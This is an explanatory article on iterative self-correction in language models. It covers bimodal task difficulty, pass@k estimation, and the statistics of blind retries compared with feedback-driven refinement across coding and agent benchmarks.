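# Bimodal task difficulty and the limits of iterative self-correction in language models

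## What is a self-correction loop, and what is bimodal difficulty?

In a self-correction loop, a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants) attempts a task, something checks the result, and the model tries again with the failed attempt in its prompt. These loops are now common in software work. *Getting started with loops*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a cycle in which Claude gathers context, acts, checks its work, repeats if needed and then responds.

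Whether repeated self-correction achieves more than a fresh start depends partly on how a model's chance of success varies from task to task. In one pattern, called bimodal difficulty, the model solves most tasks either nearly always or nearly never, with few in between.

### One loop, step by step

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and supplies two tests. The model writes:

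```python
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

This is an attempt, meaning one complete try at a task that ends in an answer that can be checked. The verifier is whatever accepts or rejects the attempt. It may be a test suite, a proof checker, a trained model or the model that made the attempt, asked to review its own work. Here the verifier is the two tests. The code passes the test on [5, 1, 3] by returning 3. It fails the test on [4, 1, 3, 2] by returning 3 instead of 2.5, because it takes the upper of the two middle numbers instead of averaging them.

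The loop now builds a new prompt from the original request, the failed code and the test message. The second attempt adds a branch for lists of even length, both tests pass, and the loop stops. The loop also needs a limit on attempts, since on some tasks no attempt will ever pass. A pass means only that the verifier accepted the code. The function still crashes on an empty list, which neither test covers.

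Where one attempt ends is partly a convention. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for a "like" button. Claude reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns the result. The user then checks it by hand and writes the next prompt. Claude may edit and test several times within what the user counts as one attempt, so a per-attempt success rate means little unless we know what an attempt could include.

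After a failure, the easiest retry to set up is blind resampling, which sends the original prompt again without the failed code. Refinement is any further attempt the model makes with the earlier one in its context, and is also called self-repair when the output is code. Intrinsic self-correction is refinement in which the prompt contains the failed code and a request to look for mistakes, but no information from outside the model. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use that term for models that "improve their own output through iterative refinement".

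Refinement can also use feedback, such as an error message, a failing test or a person's comment. "Expected 2.5, got 3" is more informative than "wrong", but even "wrong" gives the model new information if it is true. Oracle feedback is feedback that accurately indicates whether the answer is correct. The remaining move is escalation, which means handing the task to a stronger model, a slower reasoning mode or a person.

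### The early claims

Two papers from March 2023 did much to raise hopes that models could improve their own answers. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used a single model with three prompts, which asked for a first answer, feedback on that answer, and a rewrite based on the feedback. The cycle ran at most four times, ending early if the feedback contained a signal to stop, and each new prompt included the earlier answers and feedback. With GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, the loop beat a single attempt by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks.

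That average combines very different results. GPT-4's score rose from 25.4% to 74.6% on dialogue responses, which were scored by which reply a judge preferred, but only from 92.9% to 93.1% on mathematics problems, where an answer is right or wrong. ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and gains there exceeded 5 points only when an outside source could identify wrong answers. To test whether extra samples alone might explain the gains, Madaan and colleagues compared one refined ChatGPT output with four unrefined ones, and human judges still preferred the refined one to all four. This is fair evidence that refinement improves style and polish, but it doesn't show whether refinement finds correct answers that resampling would miss. A weaker model, Vicuna-13B, could barely run the loop and often repeated its old output even with correct feedback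 in the prompt.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) covers programming, question answering, and agents, which are models that act in an environment over many steps. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the next attempt starts with the last few notes in its prompt. The best-known result is on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, where GPT-4 solved 80% in one attempt and 91% with Reflexion. Within the loop, the model wrote up to six tests of its own per problem and ran those instead of the official tests.

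The same method scored slightly below plain GPT-4 on MBPP, another set of Python problems (77.1% against 80.1%). Shinn and colleagues also took the loop apart, on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

| GPT-4 on 50 hard Rust problems | Solved |
| --- | --- |
| One attempt | 60% |
| Reflection, but no tests | 52% |
| Tests, but no reflection | 60% |
| Tests and reflection | 68% |

Without tests, the model could not reliably tell a correct program from a broken one, and it damaged programs that already worked. Starchat-beta, a weaker open model, scored 26% on HumanEval both with and without Reflexion.

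The main comparison in both papers was with a baseline that had no such loop, and for most tasks that meant a single attempt. But a loop makes several attempts, and several attempts of any kind tend to do better than one. Self-Refine with three rounds of criticism calls the model seven times. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, argues that the fair rival is therefore seven independent attempts with the most common answer returned, a method known as majority voting or self-consistency. (On mathematics questions, with open models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, neither Self-Refine nor Reflexion reliably beat that rival at equal cost.)

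### Why a second try can differ from the first

Resampling works only because the same prompt can lead to different outputs. At each step the model computes a score for every possible next token, and a random draw picks one. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the high scores. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

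If two candidate tokens have scores 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has probability 0.73 at T = 1, 0.88 at T = 0.5 and 0.62 at T = 2. As T approaches 0, its probability approaches 1, so "temperature 0" is shorthand for always choosing the most likely token. A long answer involves thousands of these random draws. In an agent, the draws also determine which tool it calls next. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) points out that the same agent can therefore pass a task on one run and fail it on the next.

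At temperature 0 the model does not sample at random, so blind resampling should return the failed answer word for word, but sometimes it does not. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a September 2025 experiment in which Horace He sent the model Qwen3-235B the same prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The answers differed because computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the result, and on most servers that order depends on how many other requests are running. When He kept the order constant, all 1,000 answers were the same. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, such differences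 matter most in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, because a tiny early discrepancy can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different result.

So a retry at temperature 0 may differ from the first try, but only because of chance variation in server load, which makes retrying unreliable. Refinement adds the failed attempt to the prompt, which can change the output at any temperature.

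### Counting successes over several attempts

Because outcomes vary, a task's difficulty is naturally described by its per-task success probability, the chance that one fresh attempt by a given model, under a given setup, solves it. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) stress in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this probability depends on the agent and the grader as well as the task, since another agent may succeed more or less often on the same task. Averaging it over a benchmark gives pass@1, the score most leaderboards report.

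The more general measure, pass@k, is the average probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task is correct. For a task with success probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced HumanEval and OpenAI's early coding model Codex, made the measure standard. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval's 164 problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. Its success probabilities on three problems printed in the paper were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten attempts, success is almost certain on the first problem and has an 84% chance on the second, but only a 5% chance on the third.

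Nobody knows p exactly, so pass@k needs an estimate. The usual recipe is to make n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c that are correct, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts at a task succeed and k is 3. There are C(10, 3) = 120 possible groups of three attempts. C(8, 3) = 56 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/120 = 0.533. The tempting shortcut is to put the observed rate of 0.2 straight into the formula for p, which gives 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased. In effect it allows the same failed attempt to fill two of the three places, so on average it comes out too low. The version with combinations is unbiased: over many repetitions of the experiment, it averages out to the true value.

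When c is 0, the estimate is 0 for every k, but this only shows that the model never solved the task in the runs sampled. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) notes about its own tests of small coding agents that a task a model solves in one run out of ten still has a 43% chance of staying unsolved through eight runs.

pass@k also assumes a verifier that recognises the correct attempt among the k. A further-trained version of Codex solved 77.5% of HumanEval when the official tests picked the winner out of 100 attempts. When the pick went to the attempt with the highest average token probability, the figure was 44.5%, not far above the 37.7% for one attempt. The best temperature depends on k as well. For one mid-sized Codex model it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because a large batch of attempts gains from variety and a single attempt does not.

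### Two benchmarks with the same average

Imagine two benchmarks on which a model scores 50%. On the even benchmark, every task has a success probability of 0.5. On the split benchmark, half the tasks have a success probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.05. A table of pass@1 scores cannot tell them apart, but blind resampling with a perfect verifier can:

| Attempts per task | Even benchmark | Split benchmark |
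| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 54.8% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 61.3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 70.1% |

A second attempt adds 25 points on the even benchmark and fewer than 5 on the split one, because nearly all the failures on the split benchmark come from its hard half, where the next attempt will probably fail too. The split benchmark has bimodal difficulty, meaning that the probability of success is near 0 or near 1 for most tasks.

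Shinn and colleagues report a result like this on HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Their baseline agents, which had no reflection step, retried the questions they had failed the first time at temperature 0.7 and solved none of them. Shinn and colleagues took this as evidence for reflection, which did solve some of those questions. But the baseline result is also what one would expect if the failed questions had success probabilities close to zero. The Reflexion agent also got a truthful right-or-wrong signal between attempts.

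The tasks on the far side of such a gap lie beyond the model's capability frontier, the boundary of the tasks that it solves with non-negligible probability under a stated setup and budget. A claim that a task is too hard for GPT-4 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the setup. The Codex problem with success probability 0.005 is out of reach with a budget of one attempt, but 100 attempts give a 39% chance of solving it. The frontier also depends on the tools and information available to the model. In the Reflexion experiments, GPT-4 correctly answered 39% of 100 HotPotQA questions when it had to search Wikipedia for the relevant text, and 68% when the prompt already contained that text.

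The same gain from a loop can be a good or bad result, depending on how difficulty is distributed across the benchmark. Suppose a model scores 50% on its first attempts and 60% after one round of refinement. On the even benchmark, this is a bad result, because resampling with the same verifier would have reached 75%. On the split benchmark, it beats the 55% that resampling gives, so the failed attempt or the feedback must have made the model more likely to solve some hard tasks. The question for any such loop is therefore when a retry with feedback solves tasks the model would otherwise miss, and when it only gives the model another chance at tasks it could already solve.

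## Do tasks split into solved and never solved?

For at least one small model, tasks nearly split into solved and never solved. In November 2026, *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* reported eight attempts at each of 128 tasks by a coding agent built on Gemma 4 E4B, a Google model that can run on a single graphics card. Each task starts from an issue in a public Python project, and the agent succeeds if hidden tests pass after its proposed code change is applied. The agent solved 10 tasks in all eight attempts, 35 in some but not all, and 83 in none.

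Eighty-three tasks had no successes, ten had eight, and each count from one to seven had five tasks on average. The distribution therefore has a tall peak at zero and a low one at eight. If success probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, each count from zero to eight would have about 14 tasks. The per-task counts were also stable across the two separate sessions of attempts, with a correlation of 0.92. On a different set of 231 tasks, with five versions of the prompt format and 20 attempts per task, the agent never solved 135 tasks and always solved 13.

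### What eight failures can show

We can't take "never" literally, because a task with a success probability of 0.1 still has a 43% chance of going unsolved in eight attempts, as noted earlier. A common way to state the uncertainty is to find the highest success probability that would still produce eight straight failures at least 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)⁸ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.31. Sixteen straight failures lower this limit to 0.17, and lowering it to 0.01 takes 299. The usual standard error doesn't capture this uncertainty because, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, its formula gives exactly zero when no attempt succeeds.

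Two modified versions of the agent each made four attempts at every one of the 83 tasks, 664 attempts in all. If every task had a success probability of 0.1, we would expect about 66 successes, spread over about 47 tasks. The agents succeeded 10 times, on 7 tasks, an average success rate of 1.5%. The other 76 tasks remained unsolved after 16 attempts. The modified agents scored within about four points of the original overall, so their attempts are a reasonable substitute for more attempts by the original. The seven solved tasks are therefore weak evidence that the modifications let the agent solve anything new, since the original might also have solved a few of them with more attempts.

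Sixteen attempts can't distinguish a success probability of 0 from one of 0.01, because at 0.01 all 16 attempts fail 85% of the time. The difference hardly matters to someone who can make only five attempts, because at 0.01 at least one of the five succeeds only 5% of the time.

### Larger models and the tasks in between

The shares of tasks that a model always or never solves are hard to compare across studies, because each extra attempt gives a task another chance to leave one of those groups. The variance of the outcomes is a better basis. Score each attempt 1 or 0, and let μ be the average success probability over all tasks. Then

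μ(1 − μ) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)].

Var(p) measures how much the tasks differ from one another. E[p(1 − p)], the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, measures how much results vary by luck between attempts at the same task. The luck share is this second term divided by the sum of the two. It is 0% if the model solves every task either always or never, and 100% if all tasks have the same success probability. The split benchmark described earlier, with half its tasks at 0.95 and half at 0.05, has a luck share of 19%, compared with 67% for a benchmark whose success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

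Published results often contain enough data to estimate the luck term. Three attempts at a task give a mixed result with probability 3p(1 − p), so dividing the share of tasks with mixed results by three gives an estimate. The table below applies this method to *GameLogicBench* (2026), where agents program the logic of video games, and *ORAgentBench* (2026), which consists of operations research problems. A two-attempt version covers *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer through its interface.

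| Model and source | Attempts per task | Never | Sometimes | Always | Luck share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 E4B, *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* | 8 | 65% | 27% | 8% | 34% |
| GPT-5 mini, *ComponentBench* | 2 | 39% | 17% | 44% | 35% |
| GLM-5.2, *GameLogicBench* | 3 | 51% | 26% | 22% | 39% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max, *GameLogicBench* | 3 | 38% | 35% | 28% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, *ORAgentBench* | 3 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 52% |
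| Kimi-K3, *GameLogicBench* | 3 | 49% | 36% | 15% | 53% |

All six luck shares fall between those of the split benchmark and an even spread. Some of these benchmarks are small (GameLogicBench has 72 tasks), so gaps of a few points between rows mean little. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) reports a similar calculation for 522 software issues that two older Llama models had each attempted at least four times. It attributes 53% of the variation in outcomes to issue difficulty and 42% to run-to-run luck.

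*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran several agents ten times each on every task in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. In a typical set of five runs, the large open model Devstral-2 solved 49% of the tasks every time, 27% sometimes and 24% never. The smaller DeepSWE-preview solved 16% every time, 37% sometimes and 47% never. If the tasks' success rates had been spread evenly between 0% and 100%, 67% of tasks would have been in the "sometimes" group.

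The middle group depends on more than the model. At temperature 0, Devstral-2 solved 64% of the tasks per attempt in one scaffold (the program that gives the model its tools and runs its commands) and 35% in another. In the weaker scaffold, 60% of the tasks were solved in at least one of five attempts, so many tasks were solved in some attempts but not others. A small difference between runs can change the outcome. On one Django task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 wrote the same first 93 tokens. Then one run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web-development tasks changed outcome between two runs at temperature 0.

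On some benchmarks, very few tasks go unsolved in every run. In five runs reported in *AgentLens* (2026), GLM-5.1 passed 15 of 32 test scenarios every time, 16 sometimes and only one never. In Milletarì and Kundu's data, only 35 of 507 business tasks had no successes from Qwen-3.8-27b either before or after its further training.

A high average can also hide large differences between tasks. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on 33 types of office task, with ten variants of each. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 78.7% of the variants, and it handled all ten for 40.6% of the types. If every type were equally hard, only about 9% of types would have gone ten for ten. (These were ten different versions of a task, so they also test whether a skill carries over to new details.)

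Reinforcement learning gives indirect evidence. In one common method, the model makes a group of attempts at each training problem, and each attempt is compared with the group average. A group that is all correct or all wrong gives the model nothing to learn from, so *DAPO* (2025) discards such problems and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), if the model solves a problem with probability p, it needs an average of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts to produce both a success and a failure. That is 3 attempts at p = 0.5, about 10 at p = 0.1 and 100 at p = 0.01. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) attributes the largest of the accuracy gains from DAPO's four changes to this filtering, which suggests that uniform groups are common enough to hinder training. However, training itself may widen the split, because the number of all-correct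 problems rises as training goes on, while problems that the model always fails give it no signal to improve.

### Other reasons for a zero

A task may have no successes because its tests are broken. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* describes checking for this by grading every task twice before any agent tried it, once with the project's own fix and once with no change. The project's fix passed on all 580 tasks in the pool. The unchanged code passed on one task, which the study dropped. The reference fix therefore passes the tests on all 83 tasks, though the tests could still be so narrow that a different valid fix would fail.

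The small model rarely ran out of time: only 0.4% of its unsolved attempts reached the time limit, while 93% ended with a patch that failed the tests. The limit matters more for the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, which reached it in 12.6% of its attempts on another set of tasks. Some of the tasks that model never solved might be solvable with more time.

Pass-or-fail grading of long tasks also hides progress. On the 108 computer tasks of *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), models fully completed at most 14% but got part of the way on 50% to 68%. Human results can show whether the tasks are possible. In *OS-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of long, repetitive computer work, people completed 83% of the tasks and the best agent, using GPT-5.4, completed 12%. Five other agents completed none, and given the human score, faulty tasks are unlikely to explain much of that.

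*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) is the most detailed study of tasks that seem impossible. It analyses 19 coding agents that each attempted the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks once. All 19 agents failed the same 55 tasks, 12 of which need changes to no more than ten lines in a single file. Human annotators had estimated that four of the 12 would take under 15 minutes and the rest between 15 minutes and an hour. The best agent found the right file in all 12 and edited it in ten.

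Mehtiyev and Assunção trace ten of the 12 failures to the agent misjudging where to intervene. In one task, the plotting library Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution on certain screens, and saving and reloading the figure doubles it again. The agent edited four files that control the display, whereas the correct three-line patch restores the original value before saving. Of the other two failures, one occurred because the agent abandoned a correct fix partway through, and the other because it lacked knowledge of the typesetting language TeX.

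This is good evidence that a short patch can be hard to find, but weaker evidence that all 12 tasks are beyond the agents' ability. An agent that drops a correct fix might well keep it on a second attempt, but each agent had only one. The failures may also be partly due to the benchmark. The 12 tasks had about twice as many tests to pass as similarly small tasks that every agent solved (2.4 against 1.2 on average). On one Django task, the agent followed the fix suggested in the issue, whereas the official patch redesigned the code. If the tests required that redesign, the issue left out information the agent needed.

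### Pooling many models

Mehtiyev and Assunção call the distribution of difficulty across their 19 agents bimodal, although 416 tasks, or 83%, were solved by some agents and not others. Only 29 were solved by every agent, and 55 by none. We can also infer little about any one agent from the middle group, because the agents' scores ranged from 15% to 79%. If one model always solves a set of tasks and another never does, every task has a pooled success rate of 50%, even though both models are perfectly consistent.

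*RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 models three attempts at each of 58 ride-hailing tasks, such as booking a trip that fits a user's preferences. Pooled over the models, every task had a success rate between 12.5% and 87.5%, so no task looks impossible or certain. But the weakest model, a small Llama, succeeded in only four of its 174 attempts (2.3%), so it must have failed at least 54 of the 58 tasks all three times.

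Shi and Assunção compared seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per issue. There were 64 issues that no model solved, and these accounted for 45% of all the failures.

### Human ratings and model difficulty

It would be convenient if people could tell in advance which tasks a model will fail, but their ratings are a poor guide. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty from the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, a test-taker of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

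1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

The resulting difficulty scores also worked for models outside the original pool. Newer Qwen3 models did steadily worse from the easiest tenth of questions to the hardest. Human measures of difficulty mostly had weak or no correlation with these scores. On a set of school science questions, grade level and expert ratings were only weakly related to the scores. The strongest correlation was 0.56, for answer length on a set of competition mathematics problems. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with the scores on one mathematics benchmark and −0.08 on another.

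Labels can do better at ranking whole groups of tasks. On ORAgentBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 40% on tasks labelled easy, 29% on medium ones and 14% on hard ones. But it failed all three attempts on 14 of the 32 easy tasks, and it solved 11 of the 34 hard ones at least once. The label would therefore be little help in deciding whether to retry a particular task.

### Two clusters or one wide range?

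The Rasch model also shows how two clusters can arise without two kinds of task. A language model succeeds 95% of the time when its ability exceeds a task's difficulty by 3, and 5% of the time when it falls short by 3. If difficulties in a benchmark vary much more widely than that, most success probabilities will be close to 0 or 1, even if difficulty has no gap in the middle. A more able model would then solve some of the tasks that a weaker one always fails. Results on 26 tasks that both sizes of Gemma 4 attempted are consistent with this: the small model solved five at least once, and the 31-billion-parameter model solved those five and six more. Shi and Assunção's data are also consistent with it, since only 4.6% of the variation came from particular models suiting particular issues.

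The evidence therefore better supports a continuous range of difficulty, plus some tasks with a true success rate of zero because of faulty tests or missing information. Two clusters still fairly describe how a weak agent performs on hard tasks. They describe Kimi-K3 or Qwen-3.8-Max much less well, since about a third of the tasks gave mixed results within three attempts. The bottom cluster is usually the larger one, and we know least about how difficulty varies within it. A few attempts per task can't show how many of its tasks the model would solve once in 50 tries and how many once in 5,000, which largely determines how much a large retry budget would help.

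## What does one failure say about the next attempt?

A set of 200 tasks built like the split benchmark described earlier might have 100 tasks with a success probability of 0.95 and 100 with 0.05. After one attempt at each, the model has failed about 100 of them, 5 easy and 95 hard. If it tries those 100 again with the original prompt, it solves about 4.75 of the easy tasks and 4.75 of the hard ones. Neither the model nor the tasks have changed, but the success rate falls from 50% on first attempts to 9.5% on second attempts because the first round removed most of the easy tasks.

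A failure is sticky if the same model's next attempt at the task is less likely to succeed than its average first attempt. Blind resampling produces sticky failures on any benchmark whose tasks differ in difficulty, and the size of the effect depends on how much they differ.

### Several failures in a row

Averaging the first section's formula for pass@k over all the tasks of a benchmark gives

pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)ᵏ].

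The chance of success on the next attempt, after n failures, is the share of tasks that the model solves for the first time on attempt n + 1, divided by the share still unsolved after n attempts:

E[p(1 − p)ⁿ] / E[(1 − p)ⁿ].

To quantify this, we need a distribution for p. The usual choice is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which has density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ and mean a/(a + b). When a and b are both below 1, most of the density lies near 0 and 1, so difficulty is bimodal. When both are large, the density clusters around the mean.

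The beta distribution also makes the effect of a failure easy to calculate, as Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) show in *More Bang for the Buck*. A task with success probability p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the density for the tasks still unsolved is proportional to the original density multiplied by (1 − p)ⁿ. This turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a, b + n), and the chance that the next attempt succeeds is the new mean, a/(a + b + n).

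A model scores 50% with one attempt on each of these three benchmarks. "Next" is the chance that an attempt succeeds when all earlier ones have failed, and "total" is the share of tasks solved so far.

| Attempt | Beta(0.2, 0.2): next | total | Beta(5, 5): next | total | All tasks at 0.5: next | total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 14% | 57% | 45% | 73% | 50% | 75% |
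| 3 | 8% | 61% | 42% | 84% | 50% | 88% |
| 4 | 6% | 63% | 38% | 90% | 50% | 94% |

Three retries add 13 points on the bimodal benchmark, compared with 44 on identical tasks. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove more generally, in *When More Sampling Hurts*, that for a given average, any spread in difficulty lowers pass@k for every k above 1.

### The size of the drop

The drop after one failure has an exact formula for any distribution of p over tasks, not just the beta, provided that attempts at the same task are independent. The formula appears as a lemma in *RetryRoute* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, October 2026), a paper on image-editing models.

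1. The first attempt fails with probability E[1 − p].
2. The first attempt fails and the second succeeds with probability E[p(1 − p)].
3. The chance of success after a failure is therefore E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p].
4. By the definition of variance, E[p²] = E[p]² + Var(p), so E[p(1 − p)] = E[p] − E[p]² − Var(p) = E[p] · E[1 − p] − Var(p).
5. Dividing by E[1 − p] gives

chance of success after a failure = E[p] − Var(p) / E[1 − p].

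For Beta(0.2, 0.2) the variance is 0.179, so the drop is 0.179/0.5 = 0.357. This leaves 0.5 − 0.357, or the 14% in the table. Since a variance is never negative, the chance of success can't rise after a failure, and it stays level only if all the tasks have the same success probability. The same argument applies to the tasks still unsolved after the first attempt, with their own mean and variance, so the chance can't rise after any later failure.

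Dividing the formula by E[p] gives the ratio of the second-attempt success rate to the first-attempt rate, which equals the luck share from the previous section. The estimates there imply that Gemma 4 E4B would succeed about a third as often on a blind retry as on a first attempt at its software issues, and that Kimi-K3 would succeed about half as often on GameLogicBench.

Much larger samples give similar figures for older language models. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) came with logs of 10,000 attempts per problem by two Llama-3 models, on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition mathematics). Bay and Yearick used these logs to calculate difficulty shares (one minus the luck share) of 0.41 to 0.61. By the lemma, retries would succeed 39% to 59% as often as first attempts. The 70-billion-parameter Llama solved 48% of MATH problems on a first attempt,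 so a retry should solve only about 19% of the problems it has just failed.

Cui and colleagues measured the drop directly, in six open image-editing models rather than language models. Each model received an image and an instruction, such as to replace one printed word with another, and a separate judge model accepted or rejected the result. Retries were blind resamples that used the same instruction with a new random seed. Across three benchmarks and two judges, retries succeeded 17% to 53% as often as first attempts.

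One of the models, FLUX.2 [klein], passed 67% of edits on the first try but only 15% of those it had just failed. On one benchmark, eight attempts by this model solved 80.4% of the edits, whereas eight attempts at edits of identical difficulty would have solved practically all of them. The true drop may be somewhat larger than the measured one, because a second judge confirmed fewer of the passes that came after a failure. The lemma carries over to language models unchanged, but the range of 17% to 53% does not, since it depends on these models and these edits. (Cui and colleagues use the measured rates to decide when to switch to another model, a question for a later section.)

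For at least one small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a failure gives information about the task but almost none about whether the model is doing worse for a whole session. Bay and Yearick checked this with logs of the model's 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems, made in five separate sessions. Differences in difficulty gave a correlation of 0.40 between attempts at the same problem, while differences between sessions contributed 0.0007.

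### What falling and rising success rates mean

Suppose a self-repair loop solves 50% of tasks on the first attempt, then adds 7 points, then 4, then 2. Blind resampling produces the same gains on the Beta(0.2, 0.2) benchmark. Gains shrink even when every task has a success probability of 0.5, from 50 points to 25 to 12.5, because each round starts with fewer unsolved tasks. Falling gains per round therefore don't show that feedback has stopped working or that the model has got worse.

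A rise in the success rate is much more informative. If a model solves 40% of tasks on the first attempt and then 45% of the tasks it failed, blind resampling alone can't account for the rise. Meir and colleagues prove that this also holds for an imperfect verifier, as long as its false-positive and false-negative rates add up to less than 1. They count an attempt as a success only if the answer is correct and the verifier accepts it.

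To test whether the loop does more than resample, all the failures must be retried, because retrying only the promising ones would raise the success rate by itself. The retries need the same model, temperature and time limit as the first attempts, or the change in setup may explain any rise. The test also needs enough tasks to rule out chance.

Even a real rise in the success rate may not mean that the model has understood its mistake. Suppose a model guesses at random on a question with four options, gets truthful right-or-wrong feedback, and never repeats an answer it knows is wrong. Its chance of success rises from 25% to 33%, 50% and then 100% after successive failures. This is more than resampling because the model gains information from each failure, but it has only ruled out options.

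The test is also very strict. In the first section's example, one round of refinement raised a loop's score on the split benchmark from 50% to 60%, solving 20% of the failures. The loop fails the test because 20% is far below the first-attempt rate of 50%, yet it is about twice the 9.5% that blind retries achieve. It is better to compare the loop with actual blind retries on the same tasks, ideally by giving each failed attempt both kinds of retry. Comparing later rounds of two separate runs is harder, because a loop that repairs many tasks in its second round starts the third with a harder set.

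A small experiment by Meir and colleagues shows why self-correction needs to be compared with blind resampling. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, and after each failure they added the old answer to the prompt with a note that it was wrong. The model solved 81% of the problems in the first round, and 94.2% by the time it had used as many attempts as two full rounds would take. Blind resampling reached 98.2% with the same number of attempts, so the improvement alone is not evidence of successful self-correction. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, the two methods hardly differed: retries that included the old answer reached 97.5%, and blind ones reached 97.0%.

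The formulas in this section assume that attempts are independent, so they can't predict what a self-correction loop will do, because the model sees its earlier attempt. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explicitly excludes self-reflection and code repair guided by execution feedback from its mathematical model. The formulas describe blind resampling, which makes them a useful baseline for other methods.

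### The long tail of hard tasks

With hundreds or thousands of attempts, the share of tasks solved depends mainly on how many tasks have very small success probabilities. Brown and colleagues gave the first broad picture of results at this scale in 2024. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. The small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming problems, but needed 10,000 attempts per problem. Across most models and benchmarks, the gains roughly followed a power law, in which each doubling of the attempts has a similar proportional effect.

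That is odd, because progress on a single task is much faster. At p = 0.1, the chance that a task is still unsolved is 35% after 10 attempts and 0.5% after 50. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the failure rate falls exponentially on each individual problem. It then proves that the average follows a power law if, and essentially only if, the density of success probabilities follows a power law near p = 0.

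The "if" half has a short derivation, which Meir and colleagues give. Suppose the density near zero is c·pᵃ⁻¹. For large k, nearly all the tasks still unsolved have p of around 1/k or less, and for such small values (1 − p)ᵏ ≈ e^(−pk). Substituting z = pk gives

1 − pass@k ≈ (c / kᵃ) ∫ zᵃ⁻¹ e^(−z) dz,

with the integral running from 0 to infinity. The integral is a constant that depends only on a, so the unsolved share falls in proportion to 1/kᵃ. Each task drops out of the pool quickly once k is large compared with 1/p, but there are always tasks with a smaller p behind it.

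The exponent a determines how much further attempts help. Doubling the attempts solves a fraction 1 − 2⁻ᵃ of the remaining tasks, and halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/a) times as many attempts. Meir and colleagues estimate an exponent of 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval, so halving the unsolved share takes about eight times as many attempts. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite they estimate 0.12, so it takes over 300 times as many. That model needed 250 attempts per issue to reduce its unsolved share from 84% to 44%. If the power law continued to hold, reaching 22% would take around 80,000 attempts per issue.

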